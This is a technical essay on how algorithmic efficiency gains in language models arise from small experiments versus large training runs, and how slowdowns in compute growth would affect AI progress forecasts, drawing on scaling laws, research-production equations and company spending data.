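# Algorithmic progress from experiments and from scale, and what each implies for AI forecasts

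## What algorithmic progress is and how it enters a forecast

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts better algorithms among three inputs that drive the most advanced systems, along with computing power and training data. For language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots and coding agents, most published estimates put the fall in required computing power at several-fold every year. If that's right, much smaller laboratories will be able to afford to train a model in a few years that only the richest can afford today. The richest laboratories can meanwhile build something better with the machines they already own.

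Researchers find some efficiency gains by running many experiments, most of them small. Other gains are small or absent except in very large training runs. Forecasters have usually ignored this difference and assumed that efficiency improves at a steady yearly rate. That assumption does little harm while computing power keeps growing at its past pace, but it could do much more if growth slows.

### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

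Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train one model. For a language model, this is roughly $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Frontier runs are the largest training runs of their time, and the biggest have probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP. Experiment compute is what developers use for all research runs other than the final training of a released model.

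The usual yardstick of performance during training is loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average penalty for assigning too little to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that links loss to the resources spent. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

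$$L = L_0 + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

The constant $L_0$ is the irreducible loss. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so some penalty remains however large the model and however long the training text. The other two terms are the errors that come from a finite model and a finite dataset, and together they make up the reducible loss. If developers split their compute well between $N$ and $D$, the law collapses into something simpler:

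$$L(C) = L_0 + kC^{-\gamma}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, and $\gamma$ is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the reducible loss falls as compute grows. Exponents are small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured 0.093 for a modern Transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. With an exponent of 0.1, using ten times more compute leaves 79% of the reducible loss. Methods that save compute are so valuable because it takes a large increase in compute to improve a model even modestly.

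### The compute-equivalent gain

To say how good a new method is, researchers need a unit that works across different tests. Three points on a mathematics exam and a 0.1 drop in loss don't compare directly. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, translate both into training compute, in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute $C$ and without the new method, and measure its performance.
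2. Train a model with the same $C$ and with the new method, and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that the old method would need to match the better result.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

As an invented example, suppose the irreducible loss is 1.9 and the exponent is 0.1. With $10^{20}$ FLOP, the old method reaches a loss of 2.9 and the new method reaches 2.75. The old method would need $5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP to reach 2.75, because five times the compute shrinks the reducible loss from 1.0 to about 0.85, so the gain is 5. Equivalently, the new method reaches 2.9 with only $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, a fifth of what the old one needed.

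Both directions give 5 because the example assumes a scale-invariant gain, meaning the gain is the same at every amount of training compute. A scale-dependent gain changes with training compute, usually growing as compute increases. The two calculations then give different answers, and no single number describes the method. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function $f(C)$, such that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$.

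The number also depends on the reference algorithm (the older method in the comparison) and on the test. Davidson and colleagues looked at InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned to follow human instructions. The tuning improved instruction following by as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would. It was equivalent to a more than 130-fold increase on some other language benchmarks, and it didn't help on many more. A gain of 5 on one benchmark is therefore weaker than a fivefold increase in training compute, which tends to improve performance across tasks.

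### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer has $C$ FLOP and methods $A$ times as efficient as some reference, the model should perform as if the developer had spent $A \times C$ FLOP on the reference method. The usual forecast lets both factors grow at fixed yearly rates, $g_A$ and $g_C$:

$$A(t)\,C(t) = A_0 C_0 \,(g_A \, g_C)^t$$

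This step is common in the forecasting literature. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines growth of about 4× a year in the compute of the largest runs with a steady exponential improvement in efficiency, and treats the result as if the stock of hardware had grown. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts compute growth for the most compute-intensive models at about 5× a year.) *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in effective compute from pretraining, the long initial training on general text, at more than 10× a year. Including the improvements developers make after pretraining raises the figure to more than 30×. For the interval between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, the same paper multiplies a compute increase of roughly 10,000× by four years of efficiency gains at 3× a year, a factor of about 80, to get an 800,000-fold rise in effective compute.

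Differences in the yearly rate of efficiency growth compound quickly. Suppose training compute grows 4× a year for five years, or about 1,000-fold in total. Efficiency growth of 3× a year would multiply that by another 243, whereas 10× a year would multiply it by 100,000. Ho and colleagues estimated roughly the lower rate for pretraining alone. Anson Ho, the first author of that study, gave the higher rate as his best guess for all training, pretraining and afterwards, in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. His 80% interval ran from 2× to 50× a year, and he warned that his guess might change from day to day.

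Most people who build such models know that a single efficiency factor is a simplification. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), for example, combines algorithmic and data progress in one coefficient. It acknowledges the evidence that gains grow with scale, but concludes that including the effect would not change its results. Whether other models can also omit the effect depends on what they are for, and omitting it is much riskier in a forecast where compute stops growing.

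### Efficiency as a residual

Researchers don't observe $A$ directly. They can estimate how much compute went into a model and how well it performs, then infer efficiency from the performance that compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the growth in an economy's output that remains after economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital. Economists call that remainder "productivity", but it includes the effects of everything they didn't measure.

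Suppose that over some period models improved as much as they would have from a million-fold increase in compute, but compute grew only 10,000-fold. The remaining factor of 100 is attributed to efficiency, $A$. If the records are wrong and compute grew 20,000-fold, that factor should be 50. The estimate of $A$ therefore includes any error in the compute data, as well as the effect of any other cause of improvement.

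The study by Ho and colleagues is the historical starting point for most of these forecasts. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data grow exponentially with the calendar year. They compared around 90 versions of the equation by checking how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a gain of about 22,000×, much of which later work attributes to better data and larger training runs.

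Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive. No pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×, let alone 22,000×. They also warned that new methods and larger runs arrived together, so their contributions are hard to separate, and that some recent innovations might do little or nothing for small models. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so even if the 22,000× figure is right, compute accounts for the larger share of the rise.

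Better training data is probably the largest part of the residual. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objects to using the name "algorithmic progress" for whatever compute doesn't explain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training models on combinations of publicly known model recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the change in data was worth 12.0× and the change in recipe 3.7×. These runs are tiny by current standards, and the result depends on which recipe and collection represent each year. But the experiment varies data and recipe separately, which a fit to historical models can't do.

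Differences between companies cause another problem, because the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted treats every developer as equally efficient on a given date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds gaps of up to 61× in the compute that developers need to reach the same capability. It attributes only a 7.5× gain to progress shared across the field, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000×. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that the assumption of equal efficiency was false and that correcting it might make the true growth rate as much as nine times slower. He still thinks "several times per year" is about right, because quite different methods give estimates in that range. That seems a fair reading, but it gives a forecaster little more than an order of magnitude.

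### How a gain is found and where it pays off

Discussions of algorithmic progress often conflate how researchers find a gain with where the gain helps. Researchers may find a gain through many small runs or a few large ones, and it may help at every amount of training compute or mainly at large amounts. All four combinations have plausible examples, including gains from small runs that help mainly at large amounts of compute and gains from large runs that help at every amount, though people dispute where several of the examples belong.

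| How researchers find it | Where it pays off | Example | Status of the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small runs | Every scale | New activation functions (the simple non-linear step inside a network), each worth less than 2× | Mostly agreed |
| Many small runs | Mainly large scale | The Transformer, in place of the older LSTM design | Disputed: some studies find that architecture barely changes the scaling exponent |
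| A few large runs | Every scale below that of the large run | Distillation, in which a small model learns from a bigger one's outputs | Disputed: the saving leaves out the cost of the bigger model |
| A few large runs | Mainly large scale | Training models to reason at length before answering | Disputed: the idea may come from small runs |

Gundlach and colleagues base the Transformer's place in the table on its advantage over the LSTM, which widened with compute even among models of under 30 million parameters. They also list earlier studies of other architectures and tasks that found little change in exponents. The historical data don't settle whether exponents have changed, because the model Ho and colleagues used fit almost as well when exponents could drift over time as when they were fixed.

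Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger "teacher" model, reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the original training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation doesn't improve the largest training runs, so it helps developers who are catching up more than those at the frontier.

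The disagreement about reasoning training is over what "finding" a gain means. Ho guesses that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, and that the ideas behind it could have come, or did come, from small-scale work. Somebody still had to scale them up to learn that they worked. Reasoning training moves up two rows in the table if finding a gain means having the idea, but stays where it is if finding means knowing that the idea is worth using. The second meaning is more useful for forecasting, since a developer won't risk a frontier run on a method that nobody has checked.

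Other innovations are even harder to classify. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, as a constant 2× gain. Patel and Han list them among the changes whose main value was to make larger amounts of compute usable. They also suspect that the gain from careful data filtering, which is large for small models, shrinks with scale because larger models have spare capacity.

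### What sets the pace

A forecast of continued efficiency gains needs an assumption about what drives them. The simplest is that efficiency improves at a fixed rate, say 3× a year, regardless of what happens to compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) instead use an equation in which experiment compute is the only input to efficiency gains. They infer that if the growth rate of total research compute halves, so does the growth rate of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. This approach assumes away the possibility that automated researchers could keep up the pace of progress without more compute.

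Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that the size of the training runs matters most. Compute budgets for notable models grew so regularly, at about 4.1× a year, that one or two scale-dependent methods could have produced what looks like a steady stream of inventions. If so, efficiency growth will slow when the runs stop growing, even if research continues. The historical record gives little help in choosing among the three assumptions, because the compute available for research and the size of the largest runs grew together over time. The assumptions give similar forecasts until compute growth changes.

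## How experiments produce efficiency gains

In the basic experiment, a researcher trains one model with a proposed change and one without it, then checks whether the change saves compute. Testing on small models takes little compute but gives unreliable results. Large models give more reliable results, but testing every idea on them would take too much compute. Developers therefore start with many ideas on small models and test the most promising ones on progressively larger models.

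Optimisers are a good example because researchers have tested many of them in public. An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of training text. AdamW has long been the usual choice for language models, and the inventors of rival optimisers often claim that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times faster. Suppose a researcher has invented one of these rivals and wants her company to use it in its next large model.

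### The first comparison

She would start with a small model. SmolLM3, an open model from the AI company Hugging Face, illustrates the difference in scale. Its developers trained the final model, which has 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), they ran most of their ablations (tests that change one component at a time) on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, each of those tests takes about $2.7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP and the final run about $2 \times 10^{23}$, so a single test uses around 0.14% of the final run's compute.

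Developers reject some ideas without testing them. The SmolLM3 team wanted a model that could run on people's own devices, so they ruled out mixture-of-experts designs, which need a lot of memory.

Noise is the first thing that can mislead our researcher. Two runs that differ only in their random starting values end at slightly different losses. With a scaling exponent of 0.1 and a reducible loss of 1.0, as in the earlier example, a true gain of 1.2× lowers the loss by only about 0.018. If chance moves the loss of each run by 0.01 (one standard deviation, an invented figure), about one worthless idea in ten would look at least as good as a true 1.2× gain in a single pair of runs. Six runs of each version would make the real gain stand out, but would take six times the compute. A 10× gain would lower the loss by about 0.2, which she would see in a single pair of runs.

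### Tuning

An unfair baseline is probably a worse problem than noise, because repeating the runs doesn't fix it. Every optimiser has hyperparameters, settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters). If our researcher spends a month finding good settings for her optimiser and copies AdamW's from an old paper, part of the gain she measures will come from the tuning.

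*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers at four model sizes, from 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. Many of the claimed speedups over AdamW shrank once AdamW also had good settings.

Fair tuning takes a lot of compute. Trying three values for each of three settings takes 27 runs per optimiser, or 54 for the two. At the size of SmolLM3's ablations, those 54 runs would use about 7% of the final run's compute to test one candidate. A fair comparison also requires complete runs. Ma found that the ranking of two optimisers can flip before training ends, because the learning rate falls over the course of a run, so stopping early and keeping the leader can pick the wrong one.

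### The ladder of sizes

If a candidate still looks promising after tuning, researchers test it on larger models. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) covers models of 124, 210, 583 and 720 million parameters, followed by a mixture-of-experts model of 520 million, with new tuning at each size. If training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so a model of 1.2 billion parameters takes 144 times as much compute to train as one of 0.1 billion.

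Efficiency gains found in small experiments can shrink as models grow. The fastest optimisers in Ma's study, among them Muon and Soap, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Even the larger model is tiny by current standards, so it's hard to say whether any of the gain would remain in a frontier run.

Small tests can also make an idea look worse than it is. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that a Transformer needs, had a compute-equivalent gain of 1× in training, or no gain. The memory saving became valuable only as models grew. A company that tested only at the smallest size would be too optimistic about Muon and might reject multi-query attention. The SmolLM3 team adopted a related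 method, grouped-query attention, because it needs less memory, although it only matched the performance of standard attention in their ablations.

Josephson suspects that mid-sized experiments are the most informative. Large companies can run experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s (Nvidia chips for AI work), which is far less compute than a frontier run uses but far more than most independent researchers can afford. He thinks these experiments are probably enough to identify promising methods without constant frontier runs. That's plausible, but his own tests used only the one small model.

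### Combining changes and adopting them

Our researcher's optimiser now has to work alongside everyone else's improvements. Gains multiply only if they are independent, and two methods often fix the same weakness. Suppose two changes both make training more stable, and each raises efficiency 1.3× on its own. Together they would give 1.69× if their gains were independent, but might give only 1.3× if they do the same job.

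The safest approach is to measure the combination directly. Josephson's team did this for layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range), rotary embeddings (which encode the order of words) and FlashAttention (a faster way of computing attention on a chip). Together they gave an efficiency gain of about 3.5× on the small model. But ten candidates can be combined in 1,024 ways, so no company can test them all. Adding changes one at a time to the best recipe so far takes fewer experiments, although the result may depend on the order.

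Even independent improvements can produce a smaller combined gain than their individual figures suggest, because each may reduce only part of the total compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes that each use half of the total. Reducing the compute for one of them tenfold lowers the total to 55%, a gain of only 1.8×. Some components also have a natural limit. They give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips. If kernels are at 50% efficiency, research can at most double that.

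The last step is the large run. The company has usually changed many things since its previous model, and it won't train a second large model without the new optimiser just for comparison. So it learns whether the whole recipe works, but not how much the optimiser contributed.

Failures at this stage also waste the most compute. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* says the SmolLM3 team had to restart the main run at 1 trillion tokens, about 9% of the way through. It also puts ablations and debugging at more than 160,000 hours of chip time, over half as much as the final run. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) criticizes published research for describing only what worked and leaving out the sudden jumps in loss and the software bugs. Outsiders therefore probably underestimate how many runs a successful method takes.

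### What can run at the same time

With enough chips, a company can do a lot of this work in parallel. It can test many candidates and all 54 combinations of settings at once, and repeat each run with different random starting values.

Other steps have to wait for earlier results. The researcher can't choose which candidates to scale up until the small runs have finished, and she can't sensibly add a second change to the recipe until she knows whether the first one helped. Within each training run, every update also starts from the result of the last, so spreading the run over more chips shortens it only up to a point. Suppose tuning takes one week, the ladder three weeks, combination tests two weeks and the large run two months. Ten times as many chips would let the company test far more optimisers in that time, but might not get the first one into a finished model much sooner.

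Parallel work has diminishing returns. Ten teams won't make ten times the progress of one if several are testing the same idea, or if all are waiting for the same result. Economists call this "stepping on toes". *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of research in general that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

### How large the gains are

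Companies rarely publish the size of the efficiency gains they discover, so the best-known description comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic. He writes in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every frontier AI company regularly finds many "compute multipliers". These are frequently small (about 1.2×), sometimes medium-sized (about 2×) and every once in a while very large (about 10×), according to Amodei, who gives no counts or other data.

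His guess for the total was about 4× a year, up from the 1.68× that his former team at OpenAI had estimated in 2020. The 4× may include better hardware, which wouldn't count as algorithmic progress. If it is all algorithmic, a company would need seven or eight gains of 1.2× in a year, or two of 2×, provided that they multiplied fully. One 10× gain is larger than twelve gains of 1.2× combined. A company's progress in a given year could depend mostly on whether it finds one of the rare large gains, even if its researchers spend most of their time on small ones.

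Amodei illustrates a 2× multiplier with a model that costs \$5 million instead of \$10 million, or \$50 million instead of \$100 million. This treats the gain as the same at every scale, but Muon's gain evidently varies with scale. He also doesn't say how much compute it took to find the gains of each size, so his account allows for 10× gains that come from small experiments as well as ones that can be found only in large runs.

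### The research equation

To turn all this into a forecast, economists use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $R$ is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI labour (AI systems doing research tasks) and experiment compute. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how well work runs in parallel. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling research effort raises the current rate of progress by only 41%. The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder new gains become to find as efficiency improves. This is clearer after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the growth rate of efficiency, $g_A$:

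$$g_A = R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a fixed amount of research can sustain, so research effort has to keep increasing for efficiency to grow at a constant rate.

To find out how fast it has to grow, take logarithms and differentiate with respect to time. With $g_R$ as the growth rate of research effort,

$$\frac{1}{g_A}\frac{dg_A}{dt} = \lambda g_R - \beta g_A$$

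On a steady path $g_A$ is constant, so the left side is zero and

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_R$$

The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the return to research. If the return is 1, efficiency grows at the same rate as research effort, and if the return is 2, efficiency grows twice as fast as effort. These are continuous growth rates, so tripling every year is a growth rate of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

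Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. They assume that efficiency triples each year and that researchers and experiment compute each grow about threefold, so the return is $\ln 3 / \ln 3 = 1$. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the published estimates as very uncertain, with some above 1 and some below. The result is sensitive to the assumed rate of efficiency growth. With Ho's best guess of 10× a year for all training, and the same threefold growth in research effort, the return would be about 2.1.

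The equation is open to doubt, as well as the numbers. Erdil and colleagues found that historical data often can't rule out $\lambda = 0$, which would mean research effort has no effect. They also warn that analysts who count only researchers can miss the contribution of growing experiment compute. Real progress is also less smooth than the equation implies. The chess program Stockfish improved gradually between 2013 and 2024, except for a sudden jump in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks.

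The equation also has no term for the size of the largest training run. It describes progress driven only by experiments, in which a company could keep improving its algorithms at the same pace without training a bigger model, as long as research effort kept growing.

### Why cost shares matter

Researchers and chips have no common unit, so forecasters need a way to combine their growth rates. The usual method weights each input's growth rate by its elasticity, which is the percentage rise in research effort when that input grows by 1%. Nobody has measured these elasticities directly, but if a company spends its money well, each input's elasticity equals its share of the research budget.

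Suppose a company spends 60% of its research budget on experiment compute. If it minimises its costs, the last dollar it spends on compute adds as much research effort as the last dollar it spends on salaries, because otherwise it could get more by moving money from one to the other. Buying 1% more compute costs 0.6% of the budget. Since a marginal dollar is equally useful on either input, this raises research effort by as much as spending 0.6% more on both. With constant returns to scale, that increase is 0.6%. The elasticity of research effort with respect to compute is therefore 0.6, the same as compute's cost share.

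In symbols, let $X_i$ be the amount of input $i$ and $p_i$ its price. Minimising cost for a given $R$ requires $p_i = \mu\, \partial R/\partial X_i$, with the same $\mu$ for every input. The cost share is then

$$S_i = \frac{p_i X_i}{\sum_j p_j X_j} = \frac{X_i\, \partial R/\partial X_i}{\sum_j X_j\, \partial R/\partial X_j} = \frac{X_i}{R}\frac{\partial R}{\partial X_i}$$

The last step uses constant returns, under which the sum in the denominator equals $R$. This assumption is harmless, because $\lambda$ already covers any diminishing returns to total effort. The growth rate of research effort is then a weighted average of the growth rates of its inputs:

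$$g_R = \sum_i S_i\, g_i$$

The assumption that companies spend well is less safe. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when a company doesn't, the shares still reflect what it believes about the value of each input. Shortages also distort the shares, because a company that can't buy as many chips as it wants will have a compute share that understates how much another chip would help.

### What happens when compute growth slows

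Suppose the return to research effort is 1, and the company splits its research budget equally between researchers and experiment compute. If both inputs triple every year, research effort and efficiency also triple every year.

If compute growth drops to 1.5× a year while the number of researchers keeps tripling, research effort grows at the average of the two rates, $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1.5 \approx 0.75$, or about 2.1× a year. With a return of 1, efficiency growth eventually settles at the same rate.

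When compute growth slows, efficiency growth takes time to settle at its new rate. On the day of the slowdown, the company has as many researchers and chips as the day before, and new gains are no harder to find, so efficiency still grows at 3× a year. At that pace, gains keep getting harder to find as quickly as before, but research effort now grows too slowly to compensate. Efficiency growth therefore falls, which slows the rise in difficulty, until research effort can keep up again.

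How long this takes depends on $\beta$. The closed-form solution that Erdil and colleagues derive for the equation makes it possible to calculate efficiency growth in each year after the slowdown:

| Year after the slowdown | $\lambda = \beta = 0.5$ | $\lambda = \beta = 1$ | $\lambda = \beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.78× | 2.64× | 2.47× |
| Second | 2.50× | 2.32× | 2.18× |
| Third | 2.36× | 2.21× | 2.13× |
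| Fifth | 2.22× | 2.14× | 2.12× |

The return is 1 in all three columns, so growth ends at the same rate in each. But when $\beta$ is small, difficulty rises slowly and growth takes much longer to fall. In the middle column, efficiency rises 62-fold over five years. It would have risen 243-fold without the slowdown, and 43-fold if growth had dropped to its final rate immediately. A forecaster who looks only at the first year or two after a slowdown will therefore underestimate its eventual effect.

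### Inputs that replace each other and inputs that must grow together

The example also assumes that the elasticities stay at one half as researchers become plentiful relative to chips. Whether they do depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when companies can more easily replace one input with the other. It is 0 when the inputs must grow together and 1 when the elasticities stay fixed, as in the example.

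At one extreme, researchers could completely replace compute, perhaps by thinking harder about which experiments to run or getting more out of old results. As the number of researchers kept tripling, they would come to supply nearly all of the research effort, and efficiency growth would return towards 3× a year despite the shortage of compute. At the other extreme, every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute to be useful. Research effort could then grow no faster than compute, because any extra researchers would have to wait for chips, and efficiency growth would settle at 1.5× a year.

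The same company, with the same budget shares on the day of the slowdown, could then have efficiency growth of 3×, 2.1× or 1.5× a year. We can't use today's shares to predict which, because they only describe the effect of a small change from the current mix.

The testing process suggests that labour can replace some experiment compute, but not all of it. A researcher with good judgement can save many small runs by skipping worthless ideas. But she can't tell whether Muon's advantage will survive at a hundred times the compute without doing a run at that scale. The same limit may apply to AI researchers, which companies could add much faster than human staff. If chips and researchers must grow together, even a million AI researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. Attempts to measure how far labour can replace experiment compute have so far been inconclusive.

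## How much experiment compute research needs

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about \$5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, basic research, synthetic data (training text that models generate) and other research work.

Epoch AI estimated the total from press reports, which gave \$3 billion for training and \$1 billion for research that OpenAI spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed two years, so it counted \$2 billion of research spending in 2024, for a total of \$5 billion. For GPT-4.5's final run, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at \$1.50 to \$3 per chip-hour. The run would cost \$130 million if all three values were at their lowest and \$1.2 billion if all were at their highest. Even \$1.2 billion is less than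 a quarter of the total, so final runs were probably a minority of the spending.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they went public. The share MiniMax spent on final training runs is especially uncertain because training one model, Hailuo 02, could have cost anywhere from \$5 million to \$51 million.

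*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports measurements of the chip time that went into Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Developer | Period or project | Total research compute | Share in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | \$5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | \$216 million | 12.3% |
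| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | \$141 million | 22.6% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8% |

The Olmo 3 team used 4.6 hours of chip time on development for every hour of final training, while Hugging Face's SmolLM3 team used a little over half an hour on ablations and debugging. Morrison and colleagues attribute some of Olmo 3's high ratio to the number of training stages, since each has its own settings and data to test. Development took 68.5% of the chip time for pretraining but more than 91% for every later stage. It took 97.5% for the stage that covers mid-training (further training on selected data) and the choice of data mixture.

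These figures may already be out of date for the largest companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about \$50 billion on compute in 2026. In 2024 it spent roughly \$7 billion on compute for research and serving users combined.

### Why spending doesn't measure need

The share of a budget spent on experiments doesn't show how large the experiments were. Olmo 3's 6.85 million development hours would be enough for six more pretraining runs of the 32-billion-parameter model, or for 6,850 experiments of 1,000 hours each. The published totals are consistent with either, because they break the hours down by training stage and not by run.

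Spending also differs from the number of operations the chips perform. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because researchers have to debug failed jobs and chips sit idle between runs. If experiments take 90% of the money but use the chips half as efficiently, they account for 82% of the operations. Final runs can have idle time too. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, the chips that updated the model sat idle about 75% of the time while other chips generated those answers.

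We also can't tell how much of the experimentation was necessary. A company with spare chips may run a test that saves a researcher an afternoon of thought, and could drop it with little loss if chips became scarce. Other experiments might be essential, but the accounts record both kinds in the same way.

Companies that can copy methods from the leaders should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's relatively high share of spending on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that both Chinese developers still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Copying evidently doesn't remove the need to experiment, but we don't know how much more the two companies would have spent without it.

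### Estimating whether researchers can replace chips

A better clue is how companies respond to prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies should respond by shifting heavily towards chips if people and chips can easily replace each other, but if each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, the amount per researcher should hardly change.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to study whether AI systems could rapidly accelerate AI research without more chips.

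Their data are patchy. The headcounts include all staff, because the source doesn't separate researchers from salespeople. The pay figures come from financial statements for most of DeepMind's years and some of OpenAI's, and from sources such as job adverts and salary websites for the rest. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

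They describe research effort $R$ with a standard economic formula:

$$R = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $K$ is research compute, $L$ is labour, $\gamma$ is the weight on compute and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, people and chips are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of one makes the other less useful. If a company minimises its costs, with wage $w$ and compute price $r$, then

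$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

The slope is therefore an estimate of $\sigma$. It came out at 2.58, which would make people and chips strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of a frontier run. They replaced $K$ in the formula for $R$ with the number of such experiments a company can afford, $E = xK/T$, where $T$ is its training compute. The factor $x$ allows for extrapolation from smaller runs. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth the size of a frontier run, $x$ is 1,000. The equation to estimate becomes

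$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-\sigma)\ln T + \text{constant}$$

This time, $\sigma$ was estimated at −0.10. It cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the inputs must grow together.

### Why the two estimates conflict

An example shows how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose wages double, the price of compute halves, and a company increases its research compute per employee 36-fold. Labour has become four times as expensive relative to compute. The elasticity is $\ln 36/\ln 4$, or about 2.58, so the company seems to have replaced people with chips readily.

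Now suppose frontier runs also grew 36-fold. A frontier-sized experiment then costs 18 times as much as before, or nine times as much relative to wages. But the company still runs as many of these experiments per employee as before. It hasn't replaced any experiments with people despite the higher price, so the elasticity is zero.

The disagreement survives most of the checks in the paper:

| Data or method | $\sigma$, using total compute | $\sigma$, using frontier-sized experiments |
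|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but calculating compute prices differently moves the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Crossing below 1 changes the result from substitutes to mild complements, and given the margin of error on 0.89, the true value could easily be 1. I would therefore put little weight on the 2.58 estimate.

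The second estimate has a more basic problem, which is that research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so $\ln T$ is effectively on both sides of the equation. Controlling for it removes the variation in compute that $\sigma$ is supposed to explain. The estimate then depends only on whether a company with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when labour was more expensive relative to chips. There was little sign of that, but companies might have had many other reasons to hire.

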